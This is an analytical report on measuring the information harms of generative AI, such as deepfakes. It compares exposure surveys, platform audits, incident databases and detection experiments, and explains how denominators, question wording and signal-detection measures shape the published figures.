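# Measuring the information harms of generative AI when surveys and platform data disagree

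## What counts as an information harm, and four ways to measure one

Information harm is the damage done by false, misleading or impersonating content, together with the damage that follows when people lose trust in true content. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made convincing fabrications cheap to produce. These include cloned voices for fraudulent phone calls, photographs of events that never took place, and deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered media showing a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Governments, platforms and researchers have tried to measure how much information harm generative AI causes through surveys, samples of posts, collections of reported cases and experiments, and their results often differ widely.

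In a poll for the think tank Demos, taken the week before the UK's local and devolved elections of May 2026, 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician (Cooke 2026, *The Independent*). A study of viral WhatsApp messages from rural India in 2023 found that at most about 1% were AI-generated. In October 2026 Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

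These numbers measure different things, so they could all be roughly right. The pollsters counted people who remembered at least one item they believed was AI-generated. The WhatsApp researchers counted messages. Farid's estimate concerns content that draws a large audience, and it depends on what "fake" means, which could cover every AI-generated picture, however harmless, or only material meant to deceive. Checking the estimate would require defining "fake", choosing the platforms and the period, and deciding how many views count as "widely viewed". Changing any of these choices could change the answer a lot. The estimate is an expert's judgement, and it carries less weight than a count would.

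### From production to damage

Content goes through several steps between being made and doing any damage, and it can drop out at each one. Suppose someone uses a voice-cloning tool to make a recording in which a candidate for mayor promises to close the town's hospital. Making the file is production. Circulation starts when the maker posts it and other people pass it on. Exposure happens when a particular listener hears it, whether or not they realise what it is. Recognition is the listener's judgement that the voice is the candidate's or a clone. Belief or doubt comes next. The listener may accept that the hospital is under threat, or may think the voice is real and still not believe the promise. Damage is whatever results, such as a changed vote or threats against the candidate.

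Large numbers early in the chain don't necessarily lead to large numbers later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks guided by more than 100 experts, point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. Around the 2024 US election, Meta rejected nearly 600,000 requests to its own image generator for pictures of the candidates and President Biden, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024). Those requests are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how many misleading pictures from other tools reached voters.

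Some harms don't require deception or wide circulation. A sexual deepfake can injure the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is likewise harmful even when people identify it correctly. Fraud needs almost no circulation, since a scammer using a cloned voice can empty a bank account with a single phone call. AI-generated content can therefore cause severe damage elsewhere even if it makes up a small share of the content on public platforms.

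### Four methods and the links they observe

Exposure surveys ask a sample of people what they have seen. They can cover places that outsiders cannot inspect, such as family chats and closed groups, but they rely on people recognizing and remembering AI-generated content. Respondents will not report a deepfake they took for authentic, and they may report an authentic clip they took for a deepfake. The result therefore depends on their hit rate (the share of AI-generated items they correctly call AI-generated) and their false-alarm rate (the share of authentic items they wrongly call AI-generated). Surveys can also ask about damage directly, for instance whether anyone has used AI to make a sexual image of the respondent.

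A platform audit is an outside measurement of what a platform shows, labels or removes. Researchers collect a sample of posts or search results, decide which are AI-generated, and estimate their prevalence, which is their share of the content studied or of its views. This measures circulation, and also exposure if the researchers know how often people viewed each item. On private services, they can ask for data donation, in which users consent to share a record of what they received. Auditors can also mistake AI-generated content for authentic content or the reverse, so they have hit and false-alarm rates too. Audits do not measure how viewers interpreted what they saw.

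The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reported cases of harm or near-harm. A case gets in only if somebody noticed it, connected it with AI and made it public. Victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, as Bengio and colleagues note. Their chart of the OECD data shows monthly reports of events involving AI content generation rising significantly since 2021, but either more harm or more journalists looking for it could produce that rise. The databases also have no total to divide by, so they can show that a kind of harm occurs, which matters a good deal for rare and serious harms, but not its rate.

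In experiments, researchers control exposure by showing content to some participants and withholding it from others, then compare what the groups recognise or believe. Bengio and colleagues tabulate several experiments, including one on political propaganda with 8,221 participants. AI-written text raised agreement by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda by human writers. This is good evidence about how exposure affects belief, but it doesn't show how many people would have come across the text, or kept reading it, outside the study.

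Because each method covers only part of the chain, anyone who wants an estimate of the whole has to join the parts, roughly by multiplication:

people misled = people exposed × share who take the content for authentic × share of those who come to believe its claim because of it

If a fabricated clip reaches a million people, half take it for authentic, and one in ten of those changes their mind, it has misled 50,000. An audit might supply the first number, and an experiment might supply the other two. The weak point is combining them, because an effect measured in an experiment may shrink outside the laboratory, where people meet competing accounts and being wrong has worse consequences for them than for a paid participant.

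### One hundred posts, three percentages

A percentage divides the number of cases counted by a total, the denominator. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from using different denominators.

Suppose a platform has 5,000 users, who publish 10,000 posts in one week, 100 of them AI-generated. Each user views 200 posts that week, for a total of one million views. The AI-generated posts get more views than average and account for 50,000 of those views, from 2,000 different users.

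| What the researcher counts | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 AI-generated posts | 10,000 posts | 1% |
| Views | 50,000 views of those posts | 1,000,000 views | 5% |
| People | 2,000 users who saw at least one | 5,000 users | 40% |

Every row is correct, so a headline writer could say either that AI-generated content is a negligible 1% of the platform or that it reaches two users in five.

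The gap between the last row and the others grows with time because a person counts after a single encounter. If a share *p* of all views goes to political deepfakes, and they appear at random, a person who views *n* posts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one. If one view in 2,200 (under 0.05%) goes to a political deepfake, someone who views 800 posts in a month has about a 30% chance of seeing one. In real feeds, algorithms repeatedly send similar content to the same people, so a given share of views usually reaches fewer people than the formula predicts. Still, a survey result of 30% and a prevalence far below 1% do not contradict each other.

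Platforms often use another denominator, the posts that fact-checkers have already rated. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported Meta's figure that, during that year's major elections, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. An AI-generated post that no fact-checker rated is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator is also limited to certain subjects, while the denominator includes misinformation of every sort. A fake with ten million views would count the same as one with ten, and PetaPixel noted that Meta did not discuss how many impressions the AI items had received.

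### AI-generated, false and harmful

In ordinary cases, AI-generated content can be true, and content that is AI-generated or false can be harmless. A count of AI-generated content is therefore not a count of falsehoods, and neither count measures harm.

| Example | AI-generated? | False or misleading? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement with an AI-generated actor and a clear label | Yes | No | Usually not |
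| AI-generated satire that its audience takes as satire | Yes | No, it makes no factual claim | Usually not |
| Real photograph of a flood with the wrong place and year in the caption | No | Yes | It can be |
| Sexual deepfake carrying the label "fake" | Yes | It deceives nobody | Yes |
| Authentic photograph that a rival denounces as AI-generated | No | The accusation is | It can be |

Many falsehoods are made without AI. Before India's 2024 election, Meta and an alliance of fact-checkers opened a WhatsApp helpline to counter AI-generated misinformation. The head of the alliance's deepfake unit said in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that most of what people sent in had been altered by simple methods. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) says that in its more than ten years of experience, misleading bar charts have been a regular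 feature of election campaigns. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that "decline porn", posts that make cities such as London or Liverpool look more run-down than they are, is often but not always AI-generated.

Counting AI-generated posts overstates harm, because the count includes harmless advertisements and jokes. It also understates deception, because it leaves out misleading bar charts made without AI. Any claim about what AI has caused must also account for what would have happened without it. If a campaign that used an AI-generated image could have misled just as many people with an old photograph and a new caption, AI was involved in the harm but didn't add much to it. None of the four methods can show how much harm AI added by itself, though experiments that compare AI-generated material with conventional material come closest.

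### Believing fakes and disbelieving authentic material

Most public concern is about people who believe fabrications, but dismissing authentic content as fake also does damage. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, after months of warnings about AI-generated deception, a viral claim held that authentic photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, were fakes because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, explained that the plane was angled away. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures of it.

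The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling authentic evidence against them fake. The Harris case is slightly different because the false accusation targeted the person whose evidence was authentic. In both cases, the accuser doesn't need an AI tool, only an audience that knows such tools exist. An audit that counts AI-generated posts will therefore miss this harm.

CBS News began its report with a graver dispute, over who fired the Tomahawk cruise missile that struck an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Viewers of such footage can blame the wrong party if they accept a fabrication, or let the responsible party escape blame if they reject an authentic recording.

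Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will fall for fewer fakes but also reject more authentic evidence. If researchers test people only on AI-generated items, a warning campaign could look successful even though it makes people more likely to reject authentic evidence.

### How strong the evidence of real-world effects is

Bengio and colleagues say there is now robust evidence that AI-generated media causes harm, but only limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are. Most of that data comes from incident databases, not population-level studies. They write that real-world use of AI to influence people is "documented but not yet widespread", even though in experiments AI systems persuade at least as well as non-experts.

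For that second judgement, the assessment cites sources including *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), which argues that commentators overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. It also relies on AI companies' investigations of influence operations, which found little sign that people shared the material widely, and on a figure of around 1% for the AI-generated share of misleading content that social media platforms flagged. That figure is Meta's from 2024, with the denominator Meta used then. This support is weaker than the wording suggests, because company investigators can only describe operations they caught. "Not yet widespread" fairly describes what researchers had found, but those findings don't show that the problem is small. The assessment also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so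 it includes none of the 2026 elections.

A panel of 40 scientists and experts convened by the United Nations has since used stronger language. Its preliminary report on AI, published in July 2026, refers to documented cases of "elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", according to The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026). The two statements can both be true if the cases are few. But "heavily influenced" is a claim about the last link of the chain, and supporting it requires an estimate of how people would have voted without the deepfakes. The witness who described decline porn to the UK Parliament committee had spoken to quite a few people who said it affected their vote in the local elections, but warned that the link between votes and misinformation is hard to establish, partly because people do not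 always recognise that what they saw was misleading. Surveys cannot capture influence that voters did not notice.

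## Surveys that ask people what AI content they have seen

Pollsters often ask people what AI-generated content they have seen, because such surveys are quick and need no platform's permission. The percentages they publish range from single digits to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from their choices about whom to ask, how far back respondents should think, what definition to show them, how to word the question and which answers to offer.

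### Building the question

Most of these surveys use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small payment. The polling company sets quotas so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and gender, then weights the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. YouGov did this for a 2024 survey on misinformation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. A sample can match the population on age and gender and still include too many people who spend a lot of time online, who probably see more AI-generated content. The published margin of error, about three percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents, covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not what respondents forget or misjudge.

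The recall period is the time span respondents are asked to remember. A longer one collects more encounters, including some that happened before the period began. In 2024 Ofcom found that 43% of people aged 16 and over had seen a deepfake online in the previous six months, according to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity. When Ofcom asked about a single week around that year's general election, 46% were unsure whether they had seen one, according to Full Fact.

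People also disagree about what counts as "AI content". For *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), LeeYouk interviewed two creators and four viewers. One creator had used generative fill, a tool that extends a picture with invented detail, to fit magazine images to a page, and considered this a minor adjustment that needed no disclosure. Six people are too few to show how common that view is, but a survey respondent who shares it would answer "no" about a picture that a stricter respondent would count. Pollsters can also use a broad definition. According to Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (2026), the Demos election poll asked about any AI-generated video, audio or image of a politician as well as deepfakes, so a harmless campaign graphic could count.

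### The Alan Turing Institute's survey

The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 1,403 UK adults online between 31 May and 5 June 2024, about a month before the general election (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, *Behind the Deepfake*, 2024). The sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity but was better educated, with 56% of respondents having a degree-level qualification.

Respondents read a list of six types of deepfake and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether they had ever personally encountered each. About half said they had seen deepfakes of entertainers (50.2%) or deepfakes made for entertainment or education (49.3%), and 34.1% said they had seen deepfakes of politicians. The three harmful types were sexual images made without consent (18.8%), scams impersonating someone the respondent knew (9%) and other potentially harmful deepfakes (15.8%).

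The 15.8% covers only the leftover category of harmful deepfakes, with examples such as fake health advice and religious propaganda, rather than harmful deepfakes of every kind. The share of people who had encountered at least one of the three harmful types is between 18.8%, if the groups reporting each type overlapped as much as possible, and 43.6%, if nobody reported more than one type.

Concern was far higher than any of these figures, with 90.4% somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. People can reasonably worry about material they haven't seen, and the most common worry, at 94.3%, was that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material online. However, Sippy and colleagues asked about fears and concerns before they asked about exposure. The earlier questions about abuse and fraud may have jogged some respondents' memories and made others readier to report exposure.

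To check respondents' memory, the researchers also asked about six political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK, including an audio clip of the London mayor Sadiq Khan, and five that they had made up, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had come across each real deepfake and 3.5% said the same of each invented one. Sippy and colleagues take the difference, about 5.7% (the published figures are rounded), as true recall. If people misremember real deepfakes as often as invented ones, more than a third of the claimed sightings of the real deepfakes never happened.

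The 5.7% is an average per deepfake, so the share of people who had seen at least one of the six is probably higher. The subtraction could also miss some false reports, because someone who had only read a news story about the Khan clip might say they had seen it, and there were no news stories about the invented deepfakes.

### The surveys of 2026

CNET's *AI Is Taking Over Social Media* (2026) reports that 94% of US adults who use social media believe they encounter content that AI created or altered, while 44% are confident they can tell real photos and videos from AI-generated ones. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,557 US adults in April. Its *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026) reports that 67% of users of online content had seen AI-generated material they believed was false, misleading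 or incorrect. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) is based on a May poll of 1,000 US adults. In Britain, YouGov asked in February about news articles written partly by AI, and 54% of people were not sure whether they had read one.

| Survey | What a respondent had to report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CNET, US social media users | Encountering content that they believe AI created or altered | 94% |
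| Verasight, US adults | Seeing "AI on social media" sometimes, often or always | 80% |
| Pangram, US users of online content | Seeing posts or articles they believe are AI-generated, at least a few times a week | 71% |
| Pangram, US users of online content | Having seen AI-generated content they believe was false, misleading or incorrect | 67% |
| Sippy and colleagues, UK adults, 2024 | Having personally encountered a deepfake of a politician | 34.1% |
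| YouGov, British adults | Having read a news article they believe AI wrote at least in part | 26% |

The figures are lower when surveys ask about narrower kinds of content. Verasight asked, "How often do you see AI on social media?" without defining AI, so a respondent could have had in mind a fake photograph, a chatbot in the comments or an advertisement for an AI product.

The answer options matter as much as the wording. Verasight's 80%, from a survey of 1,000 people, leaves out the 8% who chose "almost never", although they do see AI now and then, and its base includes the 3% who don't use social media. Among social media users, 91% chose an answer other than "never", which is close to CNET's 94%. Among all adults surveyed, 56% chose "often" or "always".

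Pangram's results need more caution. The company gains if people worry about undetected AI text, and in its headline it describes people as "spotting" misleading content when they reported only what they believed. The age breakdown also doesn't match the total. The overall figure is 67%, but the highest for any generation is 55%, among people aged 18 to 28, and a total can't be higher than the figure for every group in it. Pangram may have calculated the generational figures from a different set of respondents, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

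### One answer, two quantities

A single survey question about how often people saw AI-generated content cannot separate how much they saw from how accurately they identified it. For example, three people might each say they "sometimes" saw AI-generated content last month. Ana saw 40 AI-generated items and recognised ten, Ben saw ten and recognised all of them, and Carla saw none but took ten authentic photographs for fakes. Surveying more people would not remove this ambiguity.

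Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, show how a sensible-looking question can have this fault. Their software tests a draft questionnaire on simulated participants before researchers pay real ones. A language model simulates 50 people of different ages, regions and occupations, and writes out its reasoning before each answer. A second stage searches that reasoning for questions that the simulated participants understood differently.

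In the paper's worked example, a researcher drafts a survey about AI-generated misinformation. One question asks how often, in the past 30 days, respondents think they encountered online content "that was created or substantially modified using AI". Simulated participants who knew little about generative AI answered "rarely" because they thought they would be bad at noticing it, while those who knew it well answered "often" because they thought they would be good at noticing it. The software flagged the question for mixing people's ability to detect AI content with their exposure to it. A participant in a pilot suggested only adding examples of the forms AI content takes. The revised question asks about content "that you believed" involved AI, "whether or not you could be certain".

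Simulated people are poor evidence of what real people would answer, and the paper doesn't use them that way. A question that allows incompatible readings is defective whether real or simulated people produce them. The new wording is an improvement because the answers now clearly describe perceived exposure, but it doesn't give a better estimate of how much AI content people actually saw.

Real surveys have the same problem, though the differences between groups don't always run in the direction the simulation suggests. In Pangram's poll, 46% of baby boomers thought they couldn't tell AI content from human content, compared with 22% of people aged 18 to 28, yet boomers were more likely to say they saw AI content every day (48% against 37%). ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* found a similar gap for content that people could not identify as AI or human, which 41% of boomers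 and 20% of Generation Z said they saw daily. ZINE suggests that older people may be more alert to the threat or may get more suspicious material in their feeds. In the Turing Institute's 2024 survey, younger people reported seeing more deepfakes. The answers alone don't show which groups really saw more.

People are likely to make large errors in both directions, mistaking authentic content for AI content and failing to notice AI content. When Americans are unsure about something online, they are six times more likely to assume it is fake than real, according to a YouGov finding in GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?*, so some reported sightings will be authentic content. Chavda (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten pages in a random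 sample of 10,000 webpages from July 2026. If the pages people read had the same share, a person reading 20 pages a week would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one that week. Some people who report seeing AI-generated articles less than once a week are therefore probably missing them, although a random sample gives an unread page the same weight as a popular one.

The problem is clearest in questions about being deceived. In October 2026, Rafferty (2026) reported a poll for Scripps News in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. Voters can answer yes only after discovering that they were fooled, so those who are still fooled will answer no.

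Other surveys ask about AI use in general, which is even further from people's own experience. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 68% of respondents thought social media companies use generative AI always or often. This is perceived prevalence, which people can form a view of without having seen any AI content. One of the simulated participants in Hazra and colleagues' example, a 63-year-old tatami craftsman, was unsure whether he had encountered AI content. He still reasoned from his trade ("If you make a better saw, more cutting gets done") to an opinion on whether AI increases false information online.

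### Can only 3% of voters tell?

Full Fact commissioned YouGov to poll 2,175 UK adults on 29 and 30 March 2026, and 3% said they find it very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine or AI-generated. The headline of The Independent's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* (2026) misreported this as 3% of voters being "able to tell if a video is real or AI", though the article gives the accurate wording further down.

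The 3% is the share of people who chose the most confident answer when rating how easy the task feels to them, so it leaves out anyone who finds it merely easy. It would also be hard to believe as a measure of ability, because someone who guesses "real" or "AI" about a single video will be right half the time. A test of ability has to be more like the one that the consumer organisation Which? commissioned in the same month, in which 514 UK adults each watched three videos from a pool of two real and two fake. Even in that test, someone guessing at random would get all three right about 12% of the time.

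How people rate their own ability to spot AI content depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. When Sippy and colleagues' Turing Institute survey asked whether people could spot a deepfake, with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure", 17.4% said yes and 66.1% were not sure. In the US, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025) reported that 57% were confident, made up of 41% who were "somewhat confident" and 16% who were "very confident". The surveys also differ in country, year and type of content, but a "somewhat confident" respondent would have had to choose between "yes" and "not sure" on the Turing Institute's scale.

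Confidence is also a weak guide to skill. In a UK test reported by IT Brief UK, people who had made AI images or videos were about twice as likely to call themselves confident as people who hadn't (63% against 32%), but they scored no better. Low confidence doesn't establish low skill either, yet Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) presents the self-assessments of 85% of respondents to a security company's poll as actual inability.

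### What surveys can establish, and better questions

Surveys are still useful because they are the only direct source on concern, and a person's belief that AI fakes are everywhere can have effects whether or not it is true. Full Fact's poll found that 80% of UK adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 27% of that group, or about 22% of all adults, said the concern had made them less likely to vote. People are poor judges of why they do things, so the 22% is better read as a sign of discouragement than as a count of lost votes.

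Surveys can also record what people do about suspect content. O'Rourke (2026) reports in *Can You Identify AI Content?* that 72% of the social media users in CNET's survey take some step to check images and videos. Sixty percent look for visual flaws such as odd shadows or distorted hands, 25% search for the item elsewhere, and 5% use a detection tool. Surveys also cover private channels, including phone calls.

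The simplest way to make exposure questions more informative is to ask what people believed they saw, keep "not sure" as an answer, and publish the share of respondents who choose it. Asking about particular items, as Sippy and colleagues did, is more informative still, because a respondent who thought the Khan recording was authentic can still remember hearing it. Adding invented items to the survey then gives an estimate of false memories. This method works only for fakes that researchers already know about, which excludes most private ones.

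Surveys can also ask respondents for a screenshot or link or, failing that, a description of the item, where they saw it and why they thought it was AI. Researchers can then check the claim. If the item turns out to be genuine, such as a real photograph with strange lighting, the report is a false alarm. The share of false alarms among checkable reports would show how inflated the raw figure is. But people will send in only what they suspected, so this method cannot find the AI-generated items they took for authentic.

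To find AI content that people did not recognize as AI, a survey question has to avoid mentioning AI. Researchers could ask respondents for the last five political videos they saw, whatever they thought of them, and classify the videos afterwards. They could also ask respondents whether they thought each video was AI-generated, which would provide both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for material from each person's own feed. Many respondents would drop out because of the effort and the loss of privacy, and those who stayed might be more organized and more trusting. A screenshot from a family chat also exposes relatives who never agreed to take part.

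## Tests of how well people and detectors tell AI-made from authentic content

Surveys can't measure how often respondents misjudge what they see, so researchers show people items whose origin is known, ask whether each one is AI-generated, and count the errors. They run the same kind of test on detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI made a picture, video or recording. Each answer has one of four outcomes, because the item is either AI-made or authentic and the answer is either right or wrong.

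| | Judged AI-generated | Judged authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Item is AI-generated | Hit | Miss |
| Item is authentic | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate comes from the top row and the false-alarm rate from the bottom row. Headlines usually give accuracy instead, which is the share of all answers that were right. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake people made.

### The same score with opposite mistakes

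Suppose Dora and Emil each judge 50 AI-generated pictures and 50 authentic ones.

| | AI-generated pictures called AI | Authentic pictures called AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 + 30 = 75 |
| Emil | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 + 45 = 75 |

Both are 75% accurate, but Dora rejects 20 genuine photographs and Emil falls for 20 fakes.

Psychologists separate skill from inclination with signal detection theory. It assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, and that AI-generated pictures give a stronger impression on average, though the two kinds overlap. The viewer says "AI" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of picture, in standard deviations. Bias is the viewer's readiness to say "AI", which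 depends on where the threshold lies, and its measure is the criterion *c*. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, give the formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Someone with a d′ of 0 calls both kinds of picture "AI" equally often. A negative *c* means the person leans towards answering "AI", and a positive *c* means they lean towards "real". Dora and Emil both have a d′ of 1.53, but her *c* is −0.51 and his is +0.51.

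A leaning toward judging content real or fake isn't necessarily a fault, because mistaking a fake for real and mistaking something real for a fake can have very different consequences. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Ignoring an authentic photograph of a broken bridge could have killed people, so a railway should treat doubtful pictures as real until it has checked. A newspaper choosing its front page has good reason to treat them as fake until it has checked.

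### How well people do

Microsoft ran the largest of these tests as an online game, in which players judged 15 images drawn at random from stock photo libraries and AI models, according to TechSpot. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people and found that 62% were correct. People chose to play, and may have been keener or more practised than the public. The 62% figure also doesn't show how often they missed AI images or mistook real ones for AI. If half the images were AI-generated, players could have reached 62% by identifying 62% of the AI images and mistaking 38% of the real ones for AI, or by identifying 84% and mistaking 60%.

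In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2025), 1,276 participants judged images, audio and video in an online survey laid out like a news feed, and got 51.2% right overall. They were right about 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of items containing AI-generated material. The higher score on authentic items reflects a tendency to answer "real" more than an ability to recognise authentic content. Participants called 35.4% of authentic items synthetic, almost the same as the 38.8% for synthetic items, so their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was only about 0.1. Those who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for those who had never heard of it.

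Microsoft's players did best on human portraits and worst on landscapes, whereas participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* scored 46.6% on images of faces and 54.7% on landscapes. The paper attributes the lower score on faces to people perceiving a face as a whole and so overlooking flawed details. That can't be a general rule if Microsoft's players found portraits easiest. The two tests used different pictures, made with different tools, and each score depends on the images used as much as on the people judging them.

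In a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*). A 54% hit rate is close to chance only if people also call about half of authentic photographs AI. Someone who catches 54% of the fakes and calls just 10% of authentic photographs AI is performing well above chance, with a d′ of 1.4. The fall from 71% to 54% is still good evidence that fakes have become harder to spot. The Microsoft researchers expected this, and wrote that their own results probably overestimate people's present ability, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

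In a smaller web test, 165 people tried to tell deliberately difficult Midjourney images from real ones, and 54% of their answers were correct. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people think they do better than this because they remember the fakes they caught and don't notice the ones that fooled them. That could also explain why confidence predicted skill so poorly in the surveys.

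But people scored well above chance in at least one recent test. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human observers correctly judged 85.7% of real portraits and 84.7% of AI-generated ones. Older observers were worse at telling the two apart, but no age group from the twenties to the sixties favored either answer.

### Videos of wars and disasters

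Crisis footage matters more than most pictures because people may act on it within minutes. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a text prompt, and the generators produced the footage that followed. This imitates a plausible way to make a fake, starting from a picture of a real event.

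Twenty students judged 17,850 real and generated clips, with three students assigned to each clip, and answered "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They recognised generated videos in 60.3% of judgements and wrongly answered "generated" in 22.8% of judgements on real videos. The recognition rate was 68.6% for videos from four open-source generators, 52.9% for videos from five commercial ones, and 40.7% for videos from Seedance 2.0, the hardest to recognise. For 633 of the generated videos, about 4% of the total, all five reviewers who saw the clip judged it to be real.

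About 90% of the clips were generated, so a student could have scored about 90% by answering "generated" every time without watching any of them. The students scored 61.5%, counting "uncertain" as wrong. Their results also varied widely despite the same training. Individual hit rates ran from 18.8% to 87.5%, and the share of real videos that a student accepted as real ran from 13.7% to 93.3%. Liang and colleagues attribute this variation to different response thresholds. Auditors who hire a few people to classify posts by eye could get very different counts depending on whom they hire.

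### Training people

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US government intelligence analysts for half an hour. An expert showed them the signs that AI image generators tend to leave, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, nonsensical objects and impossible shadows. Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 different ones afterwards, half of them AI-generated. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mostly because the analysts got better at recognising real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. The gain on AI-generated images was not statistically significant.

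The paper's own regression coefficients don't support that account of where the gain came from. One group judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group judged the sets in the opposite order. The effect of the training is therefore the difference between people who judged a set untrained and people who judged the same set trained. The coefficients imply these scores:

| Images | Correct before training | Correct after training |
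|---|---|---|
| Set A, authentic | 67% | 71% |
| Set B, authentic | 61% | 63% |
| Set A, AI-generated | 78% | 87% |
| Set B, AI-generated | 77% | 84% |

On this comparison, training added about 3 points on authentic images and 8 on AI-generated ones, or between 5 and 6 overall. The 14.2 points is the gap between the two groups' changes on authentic images, where one group's score rose by ten points between sessions and the other's fell by four. Most of that gap comes from set A being easier and the groups seeing the sets in opposite orders. The paper's signal-detection analysis, which averages over both orders, is consistent with the smaller figures. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 and the threshold moved slightly, though not significantly, towards saying "AI". If the training had mainly reduced false alarms, the threshold would have moved the other way.

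The result is still encouraging, since the analysts got better at catching fakes without becoming more suspicious of real photographs. Earlier training courses did worse on this. In one that Kamali and colleagues describe, people became nearly 20 points more accurate on AI-generated faces but 5 points less accurate on real ones. However, the estimated gains are imprecise because there were only 32 analysts, and the fakes were all static images made with the generators of the time.

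### Judging together

Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post pictures and videos, and others argue about whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the community. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score summarising commenters' views, then reveals the answer if the poster supplied it. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) compared the scores with the answers for 285 such posts and found that the community was right about 72.3% of them. It missed 24 of 119 AI-generated posts and wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI.

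The community became more suspicious over the year. Its odds of calling a real post AI rose by about 16% a month, but its success in identifying AI-generated posts improved at a similar rate, so its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Signal detection theory would describe this as a falling threshold for calling a post AI, with roughly constant sensitivity.

People posted these puzzles hoping to fool others, so the error rates probably don't apply to ordinary content. The posters also supplied the answers, and fewer than a third of the test posts had both an answer and a score.

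The formulas put the human results on one scale.

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, mixed media | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.1 | "Real" |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis videos | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.0 | "Real" |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts before training | 78% | 36% | 1.1 | "AI" |
| Elmas, Reddit community | 79.8% | 33.1% | 1.3 | "AI" |
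| Portrait test, human observers | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.1 | Neither |

There is no single human hit rate to use in a calculation. Americans told YouGov that when unsure, they are far more likely to assume something is fake, but because bias also varies by setting, their answers can't replace a measured false-alarm rate.

### Automatic detectors

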